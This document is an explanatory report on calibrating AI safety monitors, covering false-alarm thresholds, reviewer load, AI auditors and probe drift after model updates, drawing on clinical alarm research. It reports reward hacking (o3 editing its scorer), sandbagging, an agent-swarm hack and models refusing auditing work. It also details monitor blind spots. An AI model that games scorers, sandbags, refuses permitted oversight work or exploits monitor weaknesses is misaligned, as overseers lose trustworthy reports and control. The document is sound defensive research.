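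With the minimum sample, the threshold has to be set at the highest harmless score, and the monitor may miss many attacks at that level. More cases allow a lower threshold. At α = 5%, a company with 93 cases can use the second-highest score, and one with 372 can use the twelfth-highest.

Conformal calibration, the method in *ConformalGuard*, gives a weaker guarantee that needs only 19 cases for a 5% limit on false alarms. It keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average over many possible samples, but a particular company's sample could still give it a threshold that is too low.

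Neither method protects a company against an unnoticed attack in its "harmless" sample. If that attack has the highest score in the sample, the threshold will be set too high for the monitor to flag it. Someone should therefore read the highest-scoring cases before using them to set a threshold.

### Why 59 steps are not 59 cases

The calculation requires independent cases, and the steps of one task are not independent. Suppose a coding agent takes 59 actions while moving a hospital's patient database to a new server. Every action involves the same user, files and sensitive records, so if one scores high, the others probably do too. We can learn from the 59 scores how the monitor handles this migration, but little about how it will handle the next programmer's task.

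The safer approach is to count the whole task as one case and use its highest score. This also makes the threshold reflect the false alarms reviewers see, since a long task gives the monitor many chances to raise one. But collecting enough data takes longer. A team that gives its agent 20 unrelated tasks a day would need three days to collect 59 cases and about five months to collect 2,995.

### Gao's audit

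Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applied this rule to activation probes. Gao set each threshold on cases not used in training, kept it fixed, and measured the detection and false-alarm rates on separate test cases. The table gives the results for monitors that combine a probe with a text classifier. "Negative cases" are those where the predicted event did not occur.

| What the monitor predicts | Negative cases for the threshold | AUROC | Detection and false alarms, 5% budget | Detection and false alarms, 10% budget |
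|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a message is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 64%, 0.7% | 74%, 2.3% |
| Whether a chatbot will refuse a request | 372 | 0.935 | 72%, 2.4% | 78%, 9.1% |
| Whether an agent will obey a hidden instruction (AgentDojo) | 100 | 0.799 | 3%, 0% | 58%, 20.0% |
| Whether a browser agent will fail its task (ST-WebAgentBench) | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

The high-stakes monitor has an excellent AUROC but misses more than a third of true cases at the 5% false-alarm budget. Its actual false-alarm rate was only 0.7%. With 69 negative cases, the rule allows only the highest score as a threshold, and a larger sample would probably have permitted a lower one. More data would help less with refusals, where Gao gave more of the available cases to threshold-setting and detection remained too low.

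AgentDojo is the most worrying case for a company that plans to set a threshold once. The threshold and the test used different user tasks from the same benchmark. Gao had enough cases to be 95% confident that the probe's false-alarm rate would stay below 8.9% on similar tasks. On the test tasks, the probe's rate was 18.7% and the combined monitor's was 20.0%. If the two sets of tasks had been alike, the probe would have done this badly less than 0.2% of the time. A company's work could easily vary at least as much from one month to the next.

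Another version of the AgentDojo probe, which averages the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 with each run counted separately, but at the 5% budget it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker.

The browser agent had only 23 cases, and even a 10% budget needs 29. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao points out that the resulting false-alarm rate of zero is not a success, because a monitor that is switched off has the same rate.

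Gao does not conclude that probes fail in general. The four settings are not a random sample, so they can't show how often a monitor would fail in practice. Both agent tests used one 7-billion-parameter model and one layer of its activations, and AgentDojo covered only one type of attack. Both agent tests also had slightly fewer cases than Gao had set in advance. The high-stakes and refusal tests reused benchmarks whose earlier results Gao had seen. The audit did not measure the cost of human review or the benefit of stopping an agent.

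The AgentDojo result also depends on how Gao counted false alarms. Each case was up to ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any harmless attempt made the case a false alarm. When Gao later reset the threshold and counted only the first attempt, the combined monitor's false-alarm rate at the 10% budget was 11.8% (4 of 34 cases), which is consistent with the target. The 20.0% figure is therefore relevant to an agent that retries its tasks, and may not apply to one that runs each task once.

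Adding the probe to the text classifier did help in the other two settings. At the 5% budget, it raised detection of high-stakes messages from 38% to 64% and of refusals from 61% to 72%.

### Retraining on local examples

If a monitor ranks local cases badly, the company needs to retrain it or use a better one. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on synthetic conversations, then continued training it on a few examples from the intended deployment. As few as 32 local examples improved the probe significantly, and with more, it outperformed a prompted 70-billion-parameter language model. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 local examples. This resembles updating a clinical model, where the original usually contains information that a small local dataset can't replace.

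However, half of those local examples were high-stakes. A company running a medical chatbot could find 16 high-stakes conversations in a morning, but most companies could not find 16 cases of an agent stealing data.

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using 1 to 10 positive examples and either an equal number of negatives or hundreds or thousands of them. The extra negatives raised the detection rate at 1% false alarms by an average of about 9 percentage points for spam and about 3 for dishonesty. A company's large supply of harmless traffic is therefore useful for training as well as for setting thresholds.

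Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write variations on the real spam examples. Doubling the number of examples this way worked about as well as collecting twice as many real ones. Increasing the number 10- or 20-fold hurt performance, apparently because the probe began to learn the language model's writing style. They caution that spam is a simple concept for a language model, and that the method may not work for new and complex kinds of misbehavior.

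### Harms that have not happened yet

Local data cannot supply examples of harms that have never occurred in that deployment. The formula for harmless cases also applies to attacks, so to be 95% confident that a threshold misses at most 10% of attacks, a company needs at least 29 independent attacks. For a 5% limit, it needs at least 59. Anthropic's 52 real dangerous actions would be enough for the 10% limit, if they were independent, but not for the 5% limit.

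Written rules partly avoid the problem, since a company can forbid an action that nobody has yet taken. But the company still needs test cases to check whether the guard model applies the rule correctly.

The obvious remedy is to simulate the missing cases. A company can plant hidden instructions in a copy of its email system, or ask a language model to write conversations in which an agent misbehaves. The weakness of this approach is that the simulated cases may not resemble the real ones. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how much that matters by leaving out of the training data the kind of conversation used for testing. Probes trained on the remaining kinds kept the following shares of the improvement that the full training set gave:

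| What the probe detects | Synthetic training data | Real training data |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 95% | 95% |
| Replies that could injure someone | 90% | 76% |
| Whether a reply follows the user's instruction | About two thirds | 51% |

High-stakes situations seem to have a lot in common wherever they occur, so a company can probably train a probe to detect them without predicting exactly which ones it will face. Failures to follow instructions vary much more. An unjustified refusal has little in common with a summary that contradicts its source, so a probe needs examples of both. These results suggest that a shared monitor should detect new cases better when a harm is broadly similar everywhere than when it takes a different form in each workplace.

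Only about 7 to 11 synthetic examples of the right kind gave half of the possible improvement for all three concepts. Knowing which kinds to include is harder, but a company can help even if it has never suffered an attack, because it knows which tools its agent uses, who sends the agent messages and which files matter. When Checkervarty's prompts did not describe the traffic in this way, the probes for following instructions averaged an AUROC of 0.71 after 590 examples, while probes trained directly on the target conversations reached 0.98.

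A company can check for this problem before it has any real cases. Checkervarty suggests labelling the synthetic examples by kind, training the probe on one kind and testing it on the others. If the probe does badly, the company should add new kinds of example rather than more of the same kind.

Pooling real attacks from many companies avoids the artificial style of synthetic data, but the companies may not want to share. Park and colleagues used synthetic prompts because researchers can't get real logs from companies' coding agents, for privacy reasons. A developer that already processes all its customers' traffic faces fewer obstacles to pooling. Like pooled hospital data, pooled attacks are limited because they may come from workplaces with different tools and rules. They are most useful for detecting attacks that criminals reuse, such as a standard prompt injection, and least useful for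 detecting violations of one company's own policy.

### Shared scores with a local threshold

A company can combine the two sources of data by scoring cases with a shared monitor and choosing the threshold on its own harmless traffic. The developer's larger collection of attacks then determines how cases are ranked, and the company controls how many false alarms it gets. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model designed for this. The model scores each request or reply separately for 14 kinds of harm, and the paper advises teams to choose thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations.

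With thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless items in the developers' own test set, the model caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful replies. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because Ovalle and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same items they used to measure detection. The model is intended only for conversations in English, not for agents' actions.

This arrangement works only if the monitor's scores distinguish between degrees of suspicion. Ovalle and colleagues compared their model with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general language model given the policy in a prompt. At the default settings, their F1 scores on requests were almost equal, at 88.8% and 88.5%, but at the 5% limit DeepSeek caught only 46.6% of the harmful requests. Reasoning models tend to give scores very close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold enough to remove false alarms also removes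 many correct alarms. A company may therefore have to choose between a guard with rules that are easy to change and one with an adjustable threshold.

In a more extreme example, *PrefixGuard* (2026) tested monitors that warn when an agent's task is going wrong, with thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10%. In 25 of 48 runs, the monitor raised no alarms. So many successful tasks shared the highest possible score that any threshold low enough to catch a failure would have pushed false alarms over the limit. On one benchmark, however, a monitor caught 83.7% of failures with 8.8% false alarms.

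*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) found a single calibrated threshold to be a simple and effective method, but notes that the monitor is "only as good as its signal". A company that sets its threshold using only harmless traffic won't know how much detection it has given up to stay within its false-alarm limit. It can roughly estimate this by running the monitor, at the new threshold, on the developer's collection of known attacks and on simulated attacks against its own tools. If the detection rate has fallen sharply, the company needs a monitor that ranks its cases better, or enough reviewers to handle the extra alarms from a lower threshold.

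## How many false alarms does each kind of monitor raise, and who reads them?

The number of reviewers a company needs depends on both the monitor's error rates and how common true cases are in its deployment. Suppose a monitor that catches 90% of true cases and flags 1% of harmless ones is run on a million transcripts in each of two deployments. Misbehavior occurs in one transcript in 10,000 in the first deployment and one in 100 in the second.

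| | Prevalence 1 in 10,000 | Prevalence 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 10,000 |
| True alarms | 90 | 9,000 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,900 |
| PPV | 0.9% | 48% |
| Reading time per true alarm, at five minutes an alarm | 9.3 hours | 10.5 minutes |

The two deployments produce nearly the same number of false alarms, because nearly all the transcripts in both are harmless. But about half of the alarms in the second deployment are true, while reviewers in the first have to read about 112 alarms to find one true case. The monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% to reach a PPV of 48% in the first deployment. By the earlier formula for setting thresholds, certifying a rate that low would take about 30,000 independent harmless cases.

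Published false-alarm rates vary a great deal, partly because developers choose them to suit what happens after an alarm:

| Monitor | Harmless cases flagged | False alarms per million | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers | At most about 0.05% of traffic | Up to about 500 | The system refuses to answer |
| Auto mode, after both stages | 0.4% of actions | 4,000 | The action does not run |
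| Claude's self-assessment | 1% of conversations | 10,000 | Staff investigate accounts with several serious flags |
| Auto mode, first stage only | 8.5% of actions | 85,000 | A second stage reconsiders the action |

Auto mode's first stage can raise so many false alarms because no person has to read them. Similarly, *Constitutional Classifiers++* explains that the first stage of its jailbreak classifiers can flag more traffic because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. The first stage can therefore use a fairly weak classifier that needs little compute. Together with other improvements, this reduced the extra computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with Anthropic's single classifier for whole exchanges, at similar robustness.

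### Many checks on one task

The rates in the table are not directly comparable, because some count actions and others count conversations. An agent may take dozens of actions in one task. If each check has a false-alarm rate of f and the checks are independent, a harmless task gets through n checks without an alarm with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

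| False-alarm rate per check | 10 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 33% |

At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, about a third of harmless tasks with 100 checked actions would be interrupted at least once. Keeping the false-alarm rate for a whole task with ten checks at 5% would require a rate of about 0.5% per check.

These figures are probably too high for real agents, because checks on the same task tend to give the same result. If a monitor's result never changed during a task, ten checks with a 5% false alarm rate each would flag only 5% of harmless tasks. A company can find out where its own rate falls between 5% and 40% by counting how many of its harmless tasks raise any alarm. Checking less often would reduce false alarms but would also give the monitor fewer chances to catch an attack that unfolds over several steps.

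### People who stop responding

Hospital staff have long received too many alarms. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) cites studies in which 74% to 99% of alarms from patient monitors required no action. When most alarms need no action, clinicians respond more slowly to real emergencies. In some settings, they override more than 90% of the warnings from decision-support software. Many of those overrides are correct because most of the warnings were inappropriate, but the habit makes it easier to dismiss a warning that matters.

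People also miss a larger share of true cases when those cases are rare, even if they are trying to pay attention. The blogger Vivian Voss describes a 2005 *Nature* experiment by Jeremy Wolfe in which trained observers searched images for a target. They missed about 7% of targets when targets were common and 30% or more when targets were rare, even when they had been told about the effect in advance.

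If reviewers of AI transcripts behaved similarly, they would recognize about 63 of the 90 true alarms in the first deployment and 8,370 of the 9,000 in the second. The monitor and its reviewers together would then catch 63% of misbehavior in the first and 84% in the second. Reading a transcript differs from searching an image, so the actual numbers could be quite different. But a company that tests only its monitor will not find out how many true alarms its reviewers miss.

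Muting repeat alerts leaves fewer to read, but an early false alarm can then cause a later true one to be muted, as probably happened in the Tufts simulation. Muting an agent's monitor carries the same risk over a shorter time. An agent might trigger a false alarm by reading a settings file, then delete a database ten minutes later while the monitor is still muted. It would be safer to add later alarms to the same case and notify the reviewer again if the score rises sharply or a different kind of harm appears.

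Alarms can also use more context. In the system that Misro and colleagues designed, a blood oxygen level of 86% can be acceptable for a patient with a documented chronic lung disease, while a level below 94% prompts a check for other patients. In a simulation, the system suppressed 82 of 98 kinds of false alarm. The simulation included no real emergencies, so it didn't measure how many of those the system would suppress. Companies that add a filter to a noisy AI monitor need to test the filter on true alarms too.

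### What a false alarm costs

Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on what each one costs and how much a true alarm saves. Medical statisticians combine these in a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false alarms, N is the number of cases, and t is the risk at which acting on a case becomes worthwhile. At that risk, the expected gain from acting (t times the value of stopping a true case) equals the expected loss ((1 − t) times the loss from disturbing a harmless one). The loss from a false alarm is therefore t/(1 − t) times the value of a true one. For example, if stopping a leak saves $9,900 and a needless investigation costs $100, the ratio is 1/99 and t is 1%.

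With these costs, the monitor in the 1-in-100 deployment has a net benefit of 9,000 − 9,900/99, or 8,900 per million transcripts, equivalent to 8,900 true alarms with no false ones. In the 1-in-10,000 deployment, the net benefit is 90 − 9,999/99, or about −11, so the company would do slightly better without the monitor. Rearranging the formula shows that net benefit is positive exactly when the PPV is greater than t.

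A monitor should also have a higher net benefit than investigating every transcript. Suppose a miss in the 1-in-100 deployment is so harmful that a transcript is worth investigating even at a 0.1% risk. The monitor's net benefit is then about 8,990 per million transcripts, compared with about 9,009 for investigating all of them, so the company should investigate them all if it has the staff.

The best threshold can also depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose two agents each take one dangerous action in 1,000 and have the same monitor with the same error rates. One agent makes payments. A clerk can release a wrongly blocked payment in a minute, but a fraudulent one may be impossible to recover, so the company blocks a payment when its estimated risk reaches 1%. The other agent repairs a hospital's computer network at night. A wrongly blocked repair could leave doctors without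 patient records until morning, so the hospital blocks an action only when its estimated risk reaches 20%.

| Per million actions | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| True alarms | 900 | 700 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 999 |
| Net benefit for the payments agent (t = 1%) | 799 | 690 |
| Net benefit for the network agent (t = 20%) | −1,598 | 450 |

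The payments company should use the low threshold and the hospital the high one. A single threshold would be wrong for one of them even if the monitor were equally accurate at both, because the harm from each kind of error differs between them. This difference is a stronger reason for local thresholds than differences in error rates, because a better monitor would not remove it.

The weak point of the calculation is t, which someone has to estimate. A company can calculate the net benefit for several plausible values of t to see whether the best threshold changes. The company may also leave out harm to outsiders, such as the victims of a fraud planned with its chatbot, and so choose a threshold that suits it better than the public.

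### AI systems as readers

When there are too many transcripts for people to read, other AI systems have to read some of them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, relied on AI analysts when it investigated the Hugging Face incident, a 2026 hack by a swarm of AI agents. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or word fragments) long, and that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis. METR warned that its AI analysts might have made errors that nobody caught. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing.

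Hall and Thompson then tested five models as auditors on transcripts that METR's human reviewers had labelled. The transcripts included reward hacking, where an agent cheats on a task for a better score, and sandbagging, where it hides how capable it is. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news article on the study, says GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking and mentions 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

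Three false alarms for every two true ones corresponds to a PPV of 40%, which many hospitals would welcome. But PPV depends on prevalence. An auditor with a 98% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce that ratio if about 3% of transcripts contained reward hacking. If only one in 1,000 did, it would produce about 51 false alarms for each true one.

The detection rates may also overstate how well the auditors would do in practice. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 model had edited the function that scored its work, and had written in its reasoning that the official scorer would "believe every submission is correct". An agent that cheated without explaining itself would be harder to catch. Most of the sandbagging was artificial, produced by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing the instruction from its reasoning. Two newer models, Claude Fable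 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the auditing. A company that upgrades the model behind its monitor should check that the new one will still do the monitoring.

Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are not suitable where a company must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. If q is the share of transcripts that the auditor flags, then q = d × p + f × (1 − p), where d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the prevalence. Solving for p gives

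p = (q − f) / (d − f)

If an auditor with a detection rate (d) of 98% and a false alarm rate (f) of 5% flags 8% of transcripts, the estimated prevalence is about 3.2%. This estimate doesn't require anyone to read every alarm, but someone does have to measure d and f on similar transcripts.

This works poorly when misbehavior is rare. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, the same auditor flags 5.09% of transcripts. If the company believes the false-alarm rate is 4.9% instead of 5%, it will estimate a prevalence of about 0.2%, twice the true value. If it believes the rate is 5.1%, it will estimate zero.

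### When the second check repeats the first one's mistakes

A second monitor can greatly reduce the number of alarms people have to read. Suppose the first monitor flags 5% of harmless transcripts and the second wrongly keeps 2% of those false alarms. Out of a million transcripts in the 1-in-10,000 deployment, the first monitor would raise about 50,000 false alarms, and people would have to read about 1,000 of them. But if the second monitor tends to make the same mistakes as the first and keeps 35% of the false alarms, people would have to read about 17,500.

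In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), an AI auditor reviewed work by chains of AI agents after being told that there might or might not be a defect. When the work was clean but an agent in the chain had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34% of cases for chains of GPT-4.1 Mini and 63% for chains of Claude Haiku 4.5. For the Claude chains, it claimed a defect in 75% of these clean cases, compared with 40% of the cases that had one. The auditor seems to have been repeating the earlier alarm more than checking it.

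These were small, older models, and the Claude result comes from only 281 false alarms. Auto mode's second stage did much better, keeping only about one in 20 of the first stage's false alarms, but it also dismissed about one in nine of the correct ones. The difference could come from the models, the tasks or the instructions. In an earlier run of *Audit Without Verification*, the instructions stated that there was a defect, and the auditor accepted this in 62% to 83% of clean cases where no agent had raised an alarm. Developers should therefore be careful about telling a second monitor that the first has found something.

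OpenAI uses several layers to watch its own models at work inside the company. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them in this order:

- Layer 0: activation probes
- Layer 1: a model-based reviewer
- Layer 2: an investigative agent
- Layer 3: an automated investigation
- A human response

The aim is for people to step in before an incident escalates. This arrangement makes sense because probes take little enough compute to run on everything, while an investigation by an agent is worth the compute only for a suspicious case. OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the monitors.

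An audit of randomly chosen, unflagged transcripts is less likely to find missed cases when prevalence is low. In the 1-in-100 deployment, the monitor misses 1,000 cases, and a random sample of 3,000 unflagged transcripts would contain about three. In the 1-in-10,000 deployment, it misses 10, and the same sample would have a 3% chance of containing at least one.

Simulated attacks are therefore more useful where real ones are rare. Tests should measure the share of simulated attacks that reaches a person, because a later layer can dismiss a case that an earlier one correctly flagged.

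### Alarms that arrive too late

A correct alarm may still come after the damage is done. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes could warn of a failure before it began. They studied repetition loops, in which a language model gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches its length limit. These loops are easier to study than most failures because each has an onset, the token at which it starts.

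De Negri and colleagues generated about 36,000 responses from each of three small open models (Apertus, Llama and Mistral). They set each probe's threshold so that at most 5% of healthy responses in a validation set would raise an alarm, then recorded when each probe first raised an alarm in separate test responses.

On Apertus and Llama, the probes raised their first alarm before the loop began in more than half of the loops they detected, well above the rate for random alarms. The median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began. On Mistral, most first alarms came after the loop had begun, so the probes could stop a loop but usually couldn't prevent one.

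The AUROC barely reflected this difference in timing. Probes can read a model's activations at any of its layers, the successive steps of its computation. On Apertus, the AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer tested, but the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as many of the last 256 tokens before the onset as the probe at the worst layer. A rule that flagged any response that reached the length limit also had an almost perfect AUROC, because every loop ran to the limit. But that rule could never give a warning, since the response was over by then.

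Choosing a probe by how well it gave early warning on validation data worked much better than choosing by AUROC. The ranking of 27 probes by early warning on the validation data had a correlation of 0.94 with their ranking on the test data (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings). For the ranking by AUROC, the correlation was 0.33. A company that needs early warning should therefore measure it directly for each model it monitors.

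Repetition loops are a mild failure, and we can't tell from the study how early a probe could detect theft or sabotage. Even for loops, a warning of 137 to 232 tokens gives only about three to five seconds at 50 tokens a second. Software could pause the model in that time, but a human reviewer would barely have time to open the alert.

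## What happens to a monitor when the model or its users change?

A monitor can work differently a year after launch, even if the company chose a good threshold and hired enough reviewers. The developer may have released a new version of the monitored model, or the company may have opened its chatbot to different users. Hospitals have studied this kind of drift for years and often find that a prediction model still ranks patients well but its predicted risks have become inaccurate.

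### Good ranking, wrong risks

Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models that predict kidney injury during a hospital stay (*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, 2017). They used admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 and tested the models on patients from the next nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about equally well, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75. But kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions, and the models overestimated the risk. A model calibrated to the old rate would have predicted about five injuries for every four that occurred.

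The overestimate grew each year in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis on the same hospitals, found that models predicting death within 30 days of admission also kept their ability to rank patients by risk while their calibration declined.

EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, drifted much further. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011:

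| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted mortality | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed mortality | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Predicted deaths for each actual death | 1.4 | 2.7 |

EuroSCORE's AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 over the decade with no steady decline. Predicted mortality rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Actual mortality fell, probably because surgery and anaesthesia had improved, and EuroSCORE has no input for such improvements. Assuming that an intercept shift would have corrected the error, a patient with a predicted risk of 10% had a real risk of about 4% by the end of the decade. A revised model, EuroSCORE II, followed in 2012. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* reports that researchers have recently developed EuroSCORE 3 to recalibrate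 the predictions again.

### When a successful alarm looks like a mistake

A model can also become miscalibrated because people act on its predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment prevents the drop in blood pressure, the warning looks like a false alarm.

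Suppose the model predicts a 40% risk of low blood pressure for each of 100 patients, and early treatment prompted by its alarm prevents half of the expected cases. Only 20 patients develop low blood pressure, so the hospital concludes that the model overestimates risk twofold and recalibrates it. The next 100 similar patients get a predicted risk of 20%. If the alarm threshold is 30%, clinicians get no warning and don't treat these patients early, so about 40 develop low blood pressure. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this "updating away useful signals".

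Feedback can also make a bad prediction come true. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a stem-cell transplant patient a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After enough such deaths, retraining lowers the predicted chance for transplant patients to 0%. The model now seems very accurate for these patients, even if ECMO could have saved some of them.

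Accuracy after deployment is a poor guide to whether a model helps. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that a model can keep its predictive performance while its use harms patients, and that a drop in discrimination may be a sign of benefit.

When a hospital runs several models, one model's alarms change the data that another is trained on. *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (Belli, 2023) describes a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two American institutions. The researchers retrained a model after it had been in use, built a new model where another was already running, and ran two models at once. *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (ACP Internist, 2023) reports that the models could impair both their own performance and each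 other's. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid, one of the researchers, recommends that health systems track which patients a model's predictions have affected.

AI monitors that block actions can produce misleading labels in the same way. Suppose a monitor stops a command that would have deleted a customer database. Nothing is lost, so a labelling system that counts only actual damage would record a false alarm. A monitor retrained on such labels would learn to allow similar commands. To avoid this, the company should record each blocked command and label it by what it would have done, if necessary by running it on a copy of the system.

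### Detecting drift before the outcomes are known

Hospitals often have to wait to find out whether a prediction was right, and some outcomes are hard to measure. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) points out that a hospital can still watch the model's inputs. It recommends control charts, which are used in factories to track a measurement over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range.

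Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested this idea with records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. Their model predicts each day whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. To detect drift without needing to know which patients died, they run records from a sample of earlier patients and a sample of newer ones through a model trained on the earlier data, then test whether the two sets of outputs differ by more than chance would explain.

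| Change | Did the test detect it? |
|---|---|
| More or fewer male patients | No |
| Younger patients | Yes, and more strongly the younger they were |
| Patients admitted from nursing homes or acute-care centres | Yes |
| Moving a model from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Moving a model from academic to community hospitals | No |
| Fewer of two kinds of blood test at one hospital | Yes |
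| A more sensitive heart-damage test at two hospitals | No |
| The COVID-19 pandemic as a whole | No |
| The first pandemic wave, in April 2020 | Yes |

The last two rows show why the length of the period matters. Subasri and colleagues did not detect the pandemic's effect when they compared whole periods, but did when they looked at 14 days at a time. The changes in blood testing substantially worsened predictions for some groups of patients, with the AUROC falling by 0.12 for those with respiratory diseases.

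This kind of test detects changes in the patients, but it doesn't show whether the predictions are still right. With EuroSCORE, it could have shown that patients were getting older and sicker, but not that fewer were dying. Tracking outcomes alone isn't enough either. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that monitoring a model's performance is a poor substitute for monitoring its inputs, and that drift detection depends heavily on sample size.

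Subasri and colleagues also simulated updating the model from March 2019 to August 2020. Updating when the test detected drift worked better than updating at fixed intervals. Davis and colleagues also advise updating in response to rapid drift, not only on an annual schedule. The best settings used 1,000 patient encounters for each test and the previous 60 days of data for each update. Unlike the drift test, the update requires outcomes.

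The size of the benefit is doubtful. The paper reports that updating the model when drift was detected raised the AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving it unchanged. Since an AUROC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, yet the original model scored 0.75 to 0.87 in the five disease groups that the paper highlights. The 0.44 may be a misprint.

### Probes after a model update

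An activation probe can stop working properly even if the users and their requests stay the same, because an updated model computes different activations for the same text.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how probes' error rates changed after 16 public updates to models of up to 9 billion parameters. They trained a probe on the old version of each model to detect harmful prompts and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then ran the same prompts through the new version, without changing the probe or threshold, and measured the error rates again. They tested two of the updates on two datasets, for a total of 18 tests.

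The false-alarm rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when Mistral-7B went from a base model, which only continues text, to one trained to follow instructions. A company with 10,000 harmless prompts a day would have gone from about 100 false alarms a day to about 1,500. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058, its largest change in any of the 18 tests.

An update can raise a monitor's false-alarm rate without changing how often harmful prompts outscore harmless ones. If the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed and an update raises every prompt's score by 1.3 standard deviations of that distribution, the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold rises from 1% to about 15%.

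Most companies would not attach a probe to a base model and later turn it into a chatbot. Updates from one instruction-following version to the next are more realistic, and the study includes four:

| Update | False-alarm rate compared with before | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1 | 2.3 times | 77% to 84% | 0.981 to 0.981 |
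| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5 | 1.0 times | 74% to 70% | 0.979 to 0.975 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 times | 73% to 74% | 0.978 to 0.977 |

The Mistral update is the most dangerous of these. The monitor would have missed nearly two thirds of harmful prompts instead of a quarter, while raising far fewer false alarms, which a company might welcome. This was the only one of the 18 tests in which the false-alarm rate fell by half or more, so we can't tell from it how common this failure is.

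The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 8 of the 9 tests in the first group of updates, nearly all of which turned base models into instruction-following ones. It at least doubled in 2 of the 9 tests in the second group, which consisted mostly of updates to models that already followed instructions. Four late training steps left the rate almost unchanged. Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference between the groups to the kind of update, because they also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups and used more varied data in the first.

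Fine-tuning a model for safety can disturb a probe more than other fine-tuning does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on general instructions and on two safety datasets. On a logarithmic scale, the false-alarm rate ended up about five to seven times as far from its target after the safety training as after the general training. The error was largest after only 25 training steps, so a company shouldn't assume that a brief fine-tune is harmless.

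### Checking the ranking or the false-alarm rate

Shire and Kim compared two ways to find out whether an update has damaged a monitor. The first looks at ranking. It raises a warning if the AUROC has fallen by at least 0.05 or is now below 0.70, criteria taken from the benchmark by Duan. The second estimates the false-alarm rate from stored harmless prompts. The company runs them through the new model, calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores, and assumes a bell curve:

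estimated false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

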